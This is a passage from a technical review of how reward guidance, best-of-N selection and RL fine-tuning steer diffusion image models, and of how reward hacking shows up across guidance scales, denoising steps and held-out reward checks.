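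*Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares universal guidance, LiDAR and a new method at scales of 1, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, again with ImageReward as the target. Increasing the scale of universal guidance from 1 to 7.5 steadily raised ImageReward and lowered CLIP similarity. If some gentle scale improves both, it is below 1, the smallest tested.

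The new method's results worsened only at a much higher guidance scale. It generates four images together and, at four of the 100 steps, moves each one towards whichever has the best-scoring denoised estimate. CLIP similarity deteriorated at a scale of 10, which the paper attributes to off-manifold steering and oversaturated colour. The method takes no gradient of the reward, so reward gradients can't be the cause. At scale 1, the guidance term is just large enough to turn an image's denoised estimate into the best one. At scale 10, the target is ten times as far along the same line, well past any image the model has proposed.

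A separate scan of the new method recorded variety, measured as the average distance between images in CLIP's representation.

| Scale | Variety | Average ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.313 | −0.001 |
| 1 | 0.319 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.315 | 0.224 |
| 3 | 0.255 | 0.490 |
| 4 | 0.245 | 0.473 |
| 6 | 0.224 | 0.506 |

Most of the gain in reward came by scale 3, but variety kept falling at higher scales. Guiding more steps had a similar effect. At scale 1, increasing the guided steps from four to 35 raised ImageReward from 0.019 to 0.707 and cut variety from 0.319 to 0.121. The exact tilt also narrows as λ grows, so a fall in variety doesn't by itself show a fault. Showing that these samples vary too little would require knowing the exact tilt's variety, which nobody can compute for an image model of this size.

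With much stronger guidance, the images visibly stop matching the prompt. *CoDe* (2025) used universal guidance to copy the style of a reference picture. At guidance scales of 12 and 24, the images closely matched the reference but contained nothing meaningful from the text prompt.

These turning points don't give a safe value of λ for other systems, because the optimum depends on the reward's units, the sampler and the measure of quality. Even Kawar and colleagues' two ImageNet classifiers had their best FID at different scales. *Efficient Controllable Diffusion via Optimal Classifier Guidance* (2025) plots reward against FID as each method's strength varies. At equal reward, it treats a higher FID as a sign of reward hacking, because the images differ more from the original model's. This allows a fair comparison between methods whose scales mean different things, although FID can also rise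 when images change in the way the user wanted.

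## Whether late denoising steps are the most vulnerable

The effect of guidance depends on its scale and may also depend on when the sampler applies it. Some researchers think that the late steps, when the image is nearly finished, cause most of the damage. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward hacking occurs mainly in the steps where the model fills in fine detail. Its method involves fine-tuning the diffusion model instead of guiding it, but most of the reasons for suspecting late steps also apply to guidance. These reasons are fairly convincing for fine adversarial texture but much weaker for missing content, which guidance can cause in the first few steps.

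### How much of a push later denoising removes

In a direction where clean images don't vary, such as the second pixel in the two-pixel example, a noisy image contains only noise, with variance h = σ². If guidance adds an offset in that direction when the noise variance is h₁, and ordinary denoising then continues down to h₂, a short calculation (not from a published paper) gives the share of the offset that remains.

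A deterministic sampler treats the whole value as noise and rescales it to the new noise level, so the remaining share is

√(h₂/h₁)

A stochastic sampler also replaces some of the old noise with fresh noise at each step, which removes more of the offset. On average, the remaining share is

(a₁/a₂)·(h₂/h₁)

where a² = 1 − h at each level. The factors for successive steps multiply together and the intermediate levels cancel, so the number of steps makes no difference. For h₂ = 0.01, the shares are as follows.

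| Noise variance when guidance adds the offset | Remaining, stochastic | Remaining, deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 32% |
| 0.02 | 50% | 71% |

On the standard linear schedule with 1,000 noise levels, the noise variance is 0.5 when about 260 levels remain and 0.02 when about 40 remain.

Real images vary slightly in almost every direction, and a denoiser can't distinguish a small offset from that variation. Some of a late offset therefore remains at the end of sampling, whereas perfect denoising would remove it all, since both formulas give zero at h₂ = 0. If clean images have a standard deviation of s = 0.1 in the offset's direction, a stochastic sampler that runs to the end keeps 1.4% of an offset added at h₁ = 0.5 and 33% of one added at h₁ = 0.02. A deterministic sampler keeps 14% and 58%.

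Denoising removes little of an offset in directions where images vary a lot. With s = 1, a stochastic sampler keeps 71% of an offset added at h₁ = 0.5, and a deterministic one keeps all of it. A push that removes a person from the scene is probably in such a direction, because scenes with and without a person are both common.

### Removing adversarial noise by diffusion

Some defences against adversarial examples rely on the same effect. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) add Gaussian noise to an image that an attacker has altered, then remove the noise with a diffusion model before passing the image to a classifier. The noise must be strong enough to mask the attack but not so strong that it erases the object. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the best amount of noise was 7.5% of the way through the noising process for an attack that makes small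 changes to pixel values and 15% for one that warps the image.

With stochastic denoising, the classifier labelled 70.6% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 39.9% with deterministic denoising. The offset calculation predicts the same ranking, but much of the gap probably arose because fresh noise made it hard for attackers to compute a useful gradient. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found that the defence loses much of its strength when the attacker knows every random draw. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, note that stronger attacks have lowered the estimate from about 70% to about 46%, and that a test controlling for randomness lowered it to 16.8%. Fresh noise should protect guided sampling less, because the sampler recomputes its gradient after every draw.

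Liu and Wei also measured the shrinkage directly by passing slightly different copies of an image through a diffusion model with the same random draws. The copies' typical distance from their common centre fell from about 1.0 to 0.24. Denoising mostly compressed differences that led off the manifold and largely preserved those along it, as the offset calculation would suggest.

Denoising can move an attacked image further from its original. With stochastic sampling, the distance between the two grew from 1.08 to 3.64, because adding and removing noise changes many details. This matters less for guidance, which has no original to recover.

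Adding more noise seems to remove more of the attack. In *NADD*, Nguyen and Ta (2026) increased the noise in both the noising and denoising stages. Their defence reached 44.23% accuracy on attacked ImageNet images, 2.07 points above the previous best.

In all these defences, the attack happens before denoising, which then runs to completion. Reward guidance is often applied until the end of sampling, so the changes it makes in the last steps are followed by almost no denoising that could remove them.

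### Rougher gradients and a falling loss

Late gradients may also be less trustworthy. Shen and colleagues proved an upper limit on how sharply a noise-averaged loss can change. For a noise-trained classifier, this limit grows as 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so it is about seven times looser at a noise variance of 0.01 than at 0.5. A particular classifier may still be smooth at low noise. The argument doesn't show whether late gradients are less trustworthy for an ordinary network that reads the denoised estimate, because its input has no noise averaging at any step.

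In the indigo-bird experiment, the classifier's loss fluctuated early and then fell quickly, which also seems to suggest that the late steps are the most vulnerable. Shen and colleagues explain that an early denoising step can change the image enough to undo the gradient's progress. Later steps make smaller changes, so the progress accumulates.

In the paper's Proposition 3.1, each gradient step reduces the loss by at least a fraction κ₁, and the next denoising step may raise it again. If the rise is always small enough compared with κ₁, the loss shrinks by at least a constant factor over each pair of steps.

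The formula for κ₁ contains the factor (v/σ²)², where v is the smallest variance, in any direction, among the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. For Gaussian data whose thinnest direction has standard deviation s = 0.1, this factor is about 0.0004 at a noise variance of 0.5 and 0.83 at 0.001. The guarantee is therefore very weak until the noise is about as small as the finest variation in the data.

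This explains when the reward responds to guidance, but not when guidance fails, because the loss also fell late in the successful run, where the image did contain the bird.

### Calibration from step to step

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. *Elucidating the Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared the calibration error of Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-trained classifier with that of an ordinary ResNet throughout 250 sampling steps on ImageNet.

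Sampling steps count down from 250, which is pure noise, to 0. The ResNet had the lower error from step 250 to about step 50, and the noise-trained classifier had the lower error from there to the end. The ResNet then guided sampling for steps 250–50, and the noise-trained classifier guided it for steps 50–0.

| Classifier | Calibration error, averaged over steps | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
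| Noise-trained throughout | 0.51 | 8.27 |
| ResNet throughout | 0.35 | 7.17 |
| ResNet, then noise-trained | 0.28 | 6.94 |

Replacing the ResNet in the last 50 steps improved FID by 0.23, which fits the idea that an ordinary network gives poor guidance near the end. But replacing the noise-trained classifier in the first 200 steps improved FID by 1.33. The gain per step was about 0.005 late and 0.007 early, so the late steps don't show a larger effect. The last 50 steps also cover more than the fine details, since the noise variance on the standard linear schedule is still about 0.34 when they begin.

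Calibration is an indirect measure of guidance quality. A classifier that gives each of 1,000 equally common classes a probability of 0.1% is perfectly calibrated, but its gradient is zero. Ma and colleagues prove that gradients become accurate if the estimated probabilities approach the true ones and remain smooth, which is a stronger condition than calibration. They also report average calibration errors of 0.28, 0.34 and 0.35 in different comparisons for what appears to be the same ResNet set-up, with an FID of 7.17.

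A classifier's gradient can also fade before the late steps do much harm. The gradient of the target class's log-probability is the gradient of its logit minus a probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients. As the target's probability approaches one, these two terms cancel. Ma and colleagues saw the gradient fade this way between steps 50 and 0.

Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025) found in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* that this can begin much earlier. Classifiers were often overconfident about half-formed images, and for the most confident quarter of samples, confidence stayed near 100% through most of sampling. An aesthetic or preference score has no built-in maximum, so its gradient could remain strong to the end.

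Ma and colleagues kept the classifier gradient from fading in the late steps by giving less weight to the logits in the normalizing term, and FID improved from 6.20 to 5.27. The change affected every step and also altered the gradient's direction, so the late steps may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that late guidance is generally damaging, because restoring mostly harmful gradients should have made the images worse.

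### The case against early steps

Early in sampling, the denoised estimate is blurry and unlike the finished images that most reward models were trained on. Shen, Li and colleagues found visible artefacts in such one-step estimates through much of the denoising process. ReFL, a fine-tuning method they discuss, avoids the early steps for this reason.

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) also consider early rewards unreliable in *Explore or Converge?*. They tracked the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the denoised estimate, and found that it changed sharply from one early step to the next. They concluded that what happens in these steps is only weakly related to the final reward. If an unreliable gradient points in a different direction at each step, its effects may largely cancel. But a consistent mistake about the layout would accumulate, and later denoising would preserve much of it.

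In the Gaussian analysis, most of the sampler's error also arises early, so Dandapanthula and Boffi's damping schedule weakens guidance most at the start. They cite research on classifier-free guidance in which schedules that change steadily in one direction worked well. This supports their schedule only indirectly, because classifier-free guidance has no reward network to exploit.

Dandapanthula and Boffi's FLUX.1 images are more direct evidence. Guidance in only five steps near the noisy end removed the welder and the artist. The later steps had no guidance, so late guidance can't have caused these failures, and ordinary denoising didn't bring the missing content back. They did not try the same guidance in the late steps, so the images show that early guidance alone can remove content, but not whether late guidance is safer.

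### Coarse changes early, fine changes late

The two sides may be describing different failures. The offset calculation shows why when extended to a reward with a constant slope b in one direction, along which clean images follow a Gaussian with standard deviation s. With constant λ and a stochastic sampler, guidance moves the finished image by λbs² on average, which is exactly the mean shift in the reward-tilted distribution.

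Each step contributes its own push multiplied by the share that survives later denoising. Adding up these contributions shows that the steps before the noise variance falls to h supply the following fraction of the total movement:

a²s² / (a²s² + h)

| Spread of clean images, s | From steps with h above 0.5 | From h between 0.5 and 0.01 | From h below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49% | 1% |
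| 0.1 | 1% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 1% | 99% |

Properties such as layout and overall brightness vary widely between images, so guidance changes them mainly in the early and middle steps. Fine pixel patterns vary little, so almost all of their change comes in the late steps. This difference in timing occurs even when guidance is exact, so it doesn't depend on a flaw in the sampler.

For the same reward slope, the movement at s = 0.01 is one ten-thousandth of the movement at s = 1. Fine patterns can therefore change the score substantially only if the reward is very steep in those directions or if many small changes add up. Adversarial examples show that ordinary image networks can have both properties.

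The FLUX.1 failures fit this division, since early guidance changed the content and Dandapanthula and Boffi don't report fine noise. The spoon image from Zhang and colleagues' trajectory optimization fits less well, because it was visibly noisy without their stabilizer, which acts mainly in the early steps. If the noise came only from late changes, an early correction should not have helped so much. But their procedure reruns sampling after each update, so an early correction also changes the input to the later steps.

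Colour also doesn't divide neatly between early and late steps. Shen, Li and colleagues report that HPSv2 favours reddish images, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed ones. An overall tint is a coarse property, but strong enough guidance can change it in late steps, and denoising won't correct the change because images naturally vary in colour.

### Experiments that change the optimized steps

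The closest comparison of early and late optimization comes from fine-tuning. Shen, Li and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on PickScore in three ways, using the noisiest quarter of the noise levels (the early steps), the cleanest quarter (the late steps), or all of them. For 200 prompts, annotators compared one image from each version and marked the worst as hacked if it was too saturated, too smooth or short of detail. Training only on the late steps markedly increased the hacking rate, and the rate was also considerable after training on all steps.

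This supports the idea that late steps are the most vulnerable, but the annotators were asked mostly about the kinds of damage that occur late. An image with a missing welder could pass if its texture looked good. The training method also reconstructs a clean image using the actual noise that the researchers had added, so early rewards were not based on the usual blurry estimate, as they are when guidance is applied early in sampling.

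A broader comparison in the same study gives less consistent results. ReFL and DRaFT-LV train only on late steps, while Direct-Align, the study's own method, includes early steps and gives late ones less weight. All three used HPSv2.1 as the target reward, and annotators rated the realism of images for 500 prompts.

| Model | Steps trained | HPSv2.1 (target) | Images with excellent realism |
|---|---|---|---|
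| Original FLUX.1-dev | None | 0.289 | 8.2% |
| ReFL | Late | 0.298 | 5.5% |
| DRaFT-LV | Late | 0.296 | 8.3% |
| Direct-Align | Early and late, with less weight on late | 0.294 | 5.9% |

DRaFT-LV raised the target reward without reducing realism, even though it trained only on late steps, while Direct-Align reduced realism despite giving those steps less weight. Timing alone clearly doesn't determine the result, but the methods differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that late training is safe. The full method of Shen, Li and colleagues also replaced the reward with the difference between an image's scores under a desirable and an undesirable description. Excellent ratings for realism rose to 38.9%, so changing the reward apparently mattered far more than changing the steps.

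Yan and colleagues divide fine-tuning into three stages and optimize the preference reward only in the middle one. They report better images and less reward hacking. But their method also gives the early and late stages their own objectives and encourages variety in the middle stage, so the results don't isolate the effect of timing.

Experiments on guidance itself are harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues added extra guidance that peaked halfway through sampling and fell to zero at both ends. FID improved from 5.57 to 5.24 at the best setting and was 5.38 at the next stronger one. Their schedule changed the total amount of guidance as well as its timing, and FID doesn't measure whether the images exploited the classifier. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) found in *AdvDiff* that classifier gradients were ineffective in early steps when the classifier was applied directly to the noisy image.

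Current methods already vary guidance across noise levels. The general update in *RadAG* (2026) allows a separate guidance strength at each step, and FreeDoM repeats guided steps only within a range of noise levels. We can learn little about the effect of timing by comparing these methods, because they also differ in how they compute and scale the gradient.

No published experiment appears to have applied reward guidance in only the early, middle or late steps and compared the images at equal target reward. The rewards must match because guidance that barely raises the score will usually look harmless. Raters in such an experiment would also need to record missing objects separately from noise and oversaturation, since a single reward-hacking rate would combine damage to content with damage to texture.

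## Whether the gradient is to blame, or any optimization of a score

Most of the failures described so far arose while a method followed a reward gradient, so the gradient is an obvious possible cause. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, mention an earlier hypothesis that fine-tuning methods with direct access to the reward's gradient are more prone to hacking. Kim and Sim hold a similar view and reduced hacking by taking the gradient from a flattened reward. Other researchers think that any strong selection on an imperfect score will fail, with or without a gradient. If they are right, replacing guidance with search won't solve the problem.

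### What a gradient finds that random sampling misses

A 512 by 512 colour image has 786,432 values. Suppose that raising any one of them by one unit changes the reward by +w or −w, in a pattern that looks random to a person. If every value moves one unit up or down at random, most of the effects cancel and the reward typically changes by about 887w. If every value instead moves one unit in the direction given by the gradient, the effects add up and the reward rises by 786,432w. The best of a million random patterns would achieve only about 0.5% of that rise.

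Selecting among ordinary samples mostly changes properties that visibly vary between them. Suppose the reward is a sum of independent Gaussian contributions from different properties. Keeping the highest-scoring samples then raises the average of each contribution in proportion to its share of the reward's variance. If fine patterns account for 1% of the variance, they account for about 1% of the increase in reward.

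The exact reward tilt divides the gain in the same way. So in this simple case, a gradient favours fine patterns only if the sampler fails, as practical samplers do, to reproduce the tilt.

### The limit on best-of-N

Best-of-N returns only images that the model has produced without any steering. Let u be the share of the model's images that score below a given image x. Any of the N draws could be x, and the other N − 1 must all score lower, so selection multiplies the density of x by

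N·u^(N−1)

This factor is never larger than N. The KL divergence of best-of-N from the original model is the average of the factor's logarithm over the selected images. Among those images, u has density N·u^(N−1) between 0 and 1, so the average of log u is −1/N and

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula is exact if no two images have the same score. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is an upper limit in general. The limit grows slowly, from 1.8 at N = 16 to 5.9 at N = 1,000.

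In the earlier example of a strange image that appears once in a billion samples, a tilt with λ = 2 made such images 99.99% of the output. Best-of-16 can raise their share to at most 16 in a billion. In the saturation example, quality fell back to its starting level when average saturation had risen by four standard deviations. Best-of-N would need to draw nearly 20,000 samples for each image it returns to raise average saturation that much.

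Selection can still make a fault much more common. If 2% of a model's images have a fault that the reward scores highly, up to 28% of images selected as the best of 16 will have it.

### One ImageNet model steered four ways

The most direct comparison dates from November 2026. Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising*, steered a single ImageNet model towards the LAION aesthetic score with four kinds of method:

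- **Gradient guidance** added the gradient of the score at the denoised estimate.
- **Best-of-N** used up to 16 samples.
- **Particle resampling** ran up to 16 samples together. At six early steps it copied the promising ones and dropped others, and at the end it kept the best.
- **A gradient-free tilt**, the researchers' own method, shifted one of the diffusion model's inputs.

The tilt is possible because the aesthetic predictor is linear in CLIP's normalized image vector z, and this diffusion model generates such a vector along with each image. Given a noisy vector, the density of the clean one is proportional to

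q(z)·exp(z̃·z − τ‖z‖²/2)

Here q is the density of clean vectors, z̃ is the noisy vector after rescaling, and τ is larger when there is less noise. Tilting by a linear reward multiplies this by exp(a·z), which has the same effect as replacing z̃ with z̃ + a. The sampler therefore adds a fixed vector to an input and never differentiates a network. (In practice the researchers also add a small quadratic term, which in theory leaves the target unchanged.)

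Strictly, a is the gradient of the reward with respect to z, so the comparison concerns only gradients that pass through CLIP to the image.

Each setting produced 1,536 images, 64 for each of 24 classes. Karczewski and colleagues measured realism as precision, here the share of generated images that lie close to a real image of the same class in the features of DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. Held-out real images scored 0.87. The team also scored the generated images with MUSIQ and NIMA, two aesthetic predictors that do not use CLIP. The last column of the table divides each method's gain in MUSIQ by its gain in LAION score.

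| Method | LAION (target) | MUSIQ | NIMA | Precision | MUSIQ gain per LAION point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.71 | 4.18 | 4.38 | 0.62 | – |
| Best-of-16 | 5.41 | 4.63 | 4.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Gradient guidance, λ = 3.5 | 5.47 | 4.36 | 4.69 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Resampling, λ = 1 | 5.46 | 4.66 | 4.97 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Gradient-free tilt, λ = 3.5 | 5.37 | 4.73 | 5.09 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Gradient guidance, λ = 5 | 5.83 | 4.41 | 4.81 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
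| Resampling, λ = 10 | 5.79 | 4.92 | 5.30 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Gradient-free tilt, λ = 12 | 5.81 | 5.09 | 5.64 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

The precision figures suggest that gradients are not especially dangerous. At a LAION score of about 5.8, gradient guidance and the gradient-free tilt both had a precision of 0.51, so strong steering reduced realism by the same amount with or without a reward gradient. Resampling kept precision at 0.58, but its images were somewhat less varied.

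Scores from the other aesthetic predictors are evidence that the gradient is to blame. For each point gained in LAION score, gradient guidance raised the MUSIQ score only about a third as much as best-of-16 or resampling did, and the NIMA score about half as much. All three predictors were trained on the same collection of photograph ratings, AVA, so a real improvement in looks should raise all three scores. Much of the gain from gradient guidance apparently affected only the CLIP-based predictor, as one would expect from an adversarial gradient, and measuring precision alone would not have shown this.

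The tilt did better than best-of-16 on this measure, possibly because best-of-16 also has a mild form of the problem. Best-of-16 selects images by the LAION score of the finished picture, so it favours pictures that the predictor overrates. The tilt uses the score of the generated vector, which has a correlation of only 0.70 with the finished picture's score within a class, so it is less likely to favour overrated pictures.

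The tilt's loss of realism doesn't prove that high scores always reduce realism. Karczewski and colleagues estimated the exact tilt by reweighting 1,024 unsteered images per class, and their method matched it in both score and precision up to λ = 3.5, where precision had fallen only to 0.59. At higher λ, too few images carry any weight for the estimate to be reliable, and the method itself starts to break down. By λ = 10, the generated vectors scored about nine standard deviations above ordinary ones, and the finished images matched their vectors less closely. The shift probably gave the diffusion model inputs unlike its training data, which a reward gradient can also do. Resampling doesn't change the inputs, which may be why it kept more realism.

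More denoising helped both methods equally. Universal guidance can repeat each denoising step several times, adding noise back between repeats. Two repeats raised precision from 0.62 to 0.71 even for unsteered images. When gradient guidance and the tilt used the same number of repeats, their precision differed by at most 0.02 at equal LAION score, but the tilt still had higher MUSIQ and NIMA scores. The repeats evidently make images more realistic without removing whatever inflates the LAION score.

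Gradient guidance can also push the score higher. At λ = 7 and above, its LAION score exceeded 6.0, the highest the tilt reached at any strength, and at λ = 40 its precision fell to 0.27. Best-of-16 can't do comparable damage because it can't get near such scores.

One version of resampling decided which samples to copy by scoring the blurry denoised estimate of each. Raising λ from 0.5 to 10 in this version lowered the final LAION score from 5.34 to 5.17. Such plug-in estimates can therefore lead a sampler to select worse images even when it takes no gradient.

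### Searching only the coarse part of the noise

In *Spectral Evolution Search*, Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) argue that reward networks are far too sensitive to fine, high-frequency patterns, so gradient ascent raises the score by adding such patterns instead of improving the content. They instead search over the starting noise without gradients. Their method splits the noise into coarse and fine parts and keeps the fine part fixed. In each round, it draws ten coarse patterns from a Gaussian, generates and scores the images, and moves the Gaussian towards the best five patterns found so far.

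With a budget of 200 images on SDXL, the search reached an aesthetic score of 6.55, compared with 6.35 for best-of-200 and 5.22 without search. PickScore reached 23.97, compared with 23.77 and 21.16. The gains over best-of-200 are small, and it is harder to tell whether the method resists reward hacking.

To test this, Ye and colleagues optimized each of five rewards in turn and checked the images on the other four. They report that their search generally beat the baselines on both the target and the held-out rewards, but they show the results only in a bar chart without numbers. They left gradient-based noise optimization (DNO) out of their main comparisons because they considered its image quality too unstable. The chart is evidence that coarse search compares well with other gradient-free methods, but it doesn't test the claim about gradients. Another limitation is that four of the five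 rewards are based on CLIP.

Their direct evidence about gradients consists of four SDXL examples in which DNO optimized PickScore for 30 steps. The average score rose from 22.7 to 26.0, and the researchers describe unnatural noise in the textures. However, the final average is well above the 23.97 that their search averaged on a larger set of prompts, so the noise may come from using the gradient or from pushing the score higher than the search did.

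The argument also has a difficulty. Ye and colleagues predict, and confirm on SDXL, that fine changes to the starting noise affect the finished image much less than coarse ones. This should weaken the gradient in the very directions they blame, unless the reward's sensitivity to fine patterns more than makes up for it. When they searched only the fine part of the noise, the aesthetic score reached 5.84, compared with 6.49 for the coarse part. This comparison isn't decisive, because the fine part has many more values and their search seems to work poorly with so many. When they searched the whole noise, the score reached only 5.96, below the 6.35 from best-of-200.

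Freezing the fine part of the noise doesn't freeze fine detail in the image, because the sampler turns coarse noise into a whole picture, including its textures. Many of the published failures, such as the missing welder and the vanished fly, also involve coarse content that this search can still change.

The best-of-N limit does not apply to this kind of search, because each round builds new candidates from earlier winners. The centre of Ye and colleagues' Gaussian moves away from zero during the search, so the noise gradually becomes less like a random draw. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues, 2025) warns that evolutionary search can drift into improbable noise and produce poor images. One of its remedies is to search over rotations of a random noise vector, which preserve the vector's length. Tang and colleagues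 added a penalty to DNO for much the same reason, so this risk comes from moving the noise, whether or not a gradient is used.

### Selection with the wrong score

Plain best-of-N can also favour the wrong images. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this "verifier hacking", where the verifier is the function that picks the winning image. Its test used FLUX.1-dev with about 96 candidates per prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, also graded the chosen images out of 100.

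| Score used for selection | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |

Selecting for either looks or match to the prompt slightly reduced the other. Gemini's grade rose in every case, so this is more a trade-off between two goals than a failure. Selecting by aesthetic score lowered five of the six accuracy measures on a benchmark of prompts about colours, shapes, numbers and positions. Most of the falls were very small, and the largest was for texture, from 0.629 to 0.583.

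Best-of-N has mild effects here partly because it optimizes so little. It raised the aesthetic score by 0.6, whereas DNO raised it by 3.7 in the tests that produced the missing fly, so we could learn little about gradients by comparing the two sets of pictures. On ImageNet, Ma, Tong and colleagues compared gradient search with a gradient-free search near the current noise and found no significant advantage from using the gradient.

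The problem also occurs outside diffusion models. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) reports verifier hacking in a model that generates images piece by piece, with selection among up to 195 candidates. When the search stayed the same but the score changed, ImageReward and a vision-language model led to the least hacking on prompts that combine several objects or attributes.

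Selection can also compound errors introduced by the gradient. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) combines gradient steps with best-of-N on ImageNet. Using different classifiers for the gradient and the selection consistently improved the results and needed up to half as much computation. If the same classifier is used for both, selection will tend to favor the images whose gradients exploited it most.

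### Reinforcement learning without a reward gradient

Fine-tuning can optimize a reward much more strongly without using the reward's gradient. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. For each prompt, the method generates 24 images, scores them, and adjusts the model to make the above-average ones more likely. The adjustment uses gradients of the diffusion model's probabilities but never the gradient of the reward.

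One reward was for correctly written text, and the other was for GenEval's checks on objects. Neither training run in this table had a penalty for moving away from the original model.

| Measure | Original model | Trained on text | Trained on GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy | 0.58 | **0.93** | 0.60 |
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.52 | **0.95** |
| Aesthetic score | 5.07 | 4.67 | 4.80 |
| PickScore | 22.40 | 21.82 | 21.92 |
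| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 8.11 | 6.73 |
| Variety | 21.8 | 18.2 | 15.6 |

Both target rewards (in bold) rose sharply, while all four measures of preference or appearance fell. He and colleagues describe noisy images with blurred backgrounds. This is strong evidence that hacking doesn't require a reward gradient, and that visible noise is not a reliable sign of one. But the noise may have a different cause from adversarial texture. A reward for legible text doesn't depend on the background, so training doesn't favor a clean one.

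A penalty on KL divergence from the original model reduced the damage, but text accuracy then reached only 0.86. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that such a penalty mostly delays hacking, since runs with and without it showed similar hacking once they reached similar rewards. That suggests the amount of optimization matters most. But the GARDO method reached a text accuracy of 0.92 with PickScore and HPSv3 no lower than the original model's. It applies the penalty mainly to the roughly 10% of images whose target reward is suspiciously high compared with their aesthetic score and ImageReward. A high score can therefore be reached without hacking, and how the optimizer reaches it matters.

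Hong and colleagues found a weakness in the rewards themselves. They used reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro, which generates images as a sequence of tokens, and saw distorted objects and duplicated limbs under every reward they tried. They also collected 202 pairs of images in which people judged one image clean and the other flawed. The aesthetic predictor gave the clean image the higher score in only 84 pairs, HPS in 108 and ImageReward in 133. Any optimizer of the aesthetic score, including best-of-N, would tend to select flawed images if the model often produced pairs like these.

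Neither study tests whether reward gradients make fine-tuning more prone to hacking, because both used only reinforcement learning. A fair test would train the same model on the same differentiable reward, once with its gradient and once without, and compare the images from the two runs at equal scores.

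## Detecting drift with held-out rewards

Guidance pushes the target reward up whether or not the image gets better, so researchers also score the finished images with held-out rewards. A real improvement should raise several measures of quality, while a pattern that exploits one network may have little effect on the others. This check takes little compute and often reveals reward hacking, but it works badly when the held-out reward is closely related to the target, which is common.

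### Sweeping the strength of guidance

The basic check has four steps.

1. Choose a target reward and several held-out rewards, including at least one with different pretraining.
2. For each prompt and random seed, generate one image without guidance and one at each of several guidance scales.
3. Score every image with every reward.
4. Plot each average score against the guidance scale, and look for the point where the target keeps rising while the held-out rewards level off or fall.

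Using the same seeds with and without guidance pairs each guided image with an unguided one, which removes much of the random variation from the comparison. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 1, the average difference over 100 pairs has a standard error of 0.1.

Results in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (Kim, Gouk and Hospedales, 2025) show such a turning point. The paper's method, Null-TTA, uses classifier-free guidance, which combines a noise prediction for the prompt with one for an empty prompt. At each denoising step, Null-TTA uses the reward gradient to change the vector that represents the empty prompt, with a penalty for straying from the original model. One setting controls how quickly the gradient steps multiply and the penalty fades during sampling, so a higher value means stronger optimization.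 The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2 as the target.

| Setting | HPSv2 (target) | PickScore | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.279 | 0.218 | 5.232 | 0.339 |
| 0.004 | 0.318 | 0.225 | 5.404 | 0.664 |
| 0.008 | 0.346 | 0.228 | 5.449 | 0.741 |
| 0.016 | 0.399 | 0.226 | 5.266 | 0.700 |

All four scores rose between the 0.004 and 0.008 settings. At 0.016, HPSv2 rose much further, but the other three fell, and the aesthetic score lost most of its earlier gain. All the scores were still above the unmodified model's, so the strongest setting may not have made the images worse than unguided ones.

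Kim, Gouk and Hospedales chose 0.008 as the default because it gave the best balance between the target and the other rewards. Using held-out rewards this way is sensible, but it makes them less independent. Anyone who picks a guidance scale by its ImageReward score has begun to optimize ImageReward and needs another measure for the final evaluation.

### Putting the rewards on one scale

Raw scores are hard to compare across papers, even for a single reward. Kim, Gouk and Hospedales report an HPSv2 score of 0.279 for the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5, while Zhang and colleagues report 23.48. Most of this difference is a factor of 100, but multiplying the first score by 100 gives 27.9, which still doesn't match the second, although both teams used prompts from the same benchmark.

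Unguided images provide a common unit. For each reward, divide the average change by the standard deviation s of its scores on unguided images:

z = (average guided score − average unguided score) / s

Karczewski and colleagues scaled the LAION aesthetic score this way in their ImageNet comparison, with s = 0.486. Gradient guidance at λ = 5 raised the score from 4.71 to 5.83, an increase of 2.3 standard deviations.

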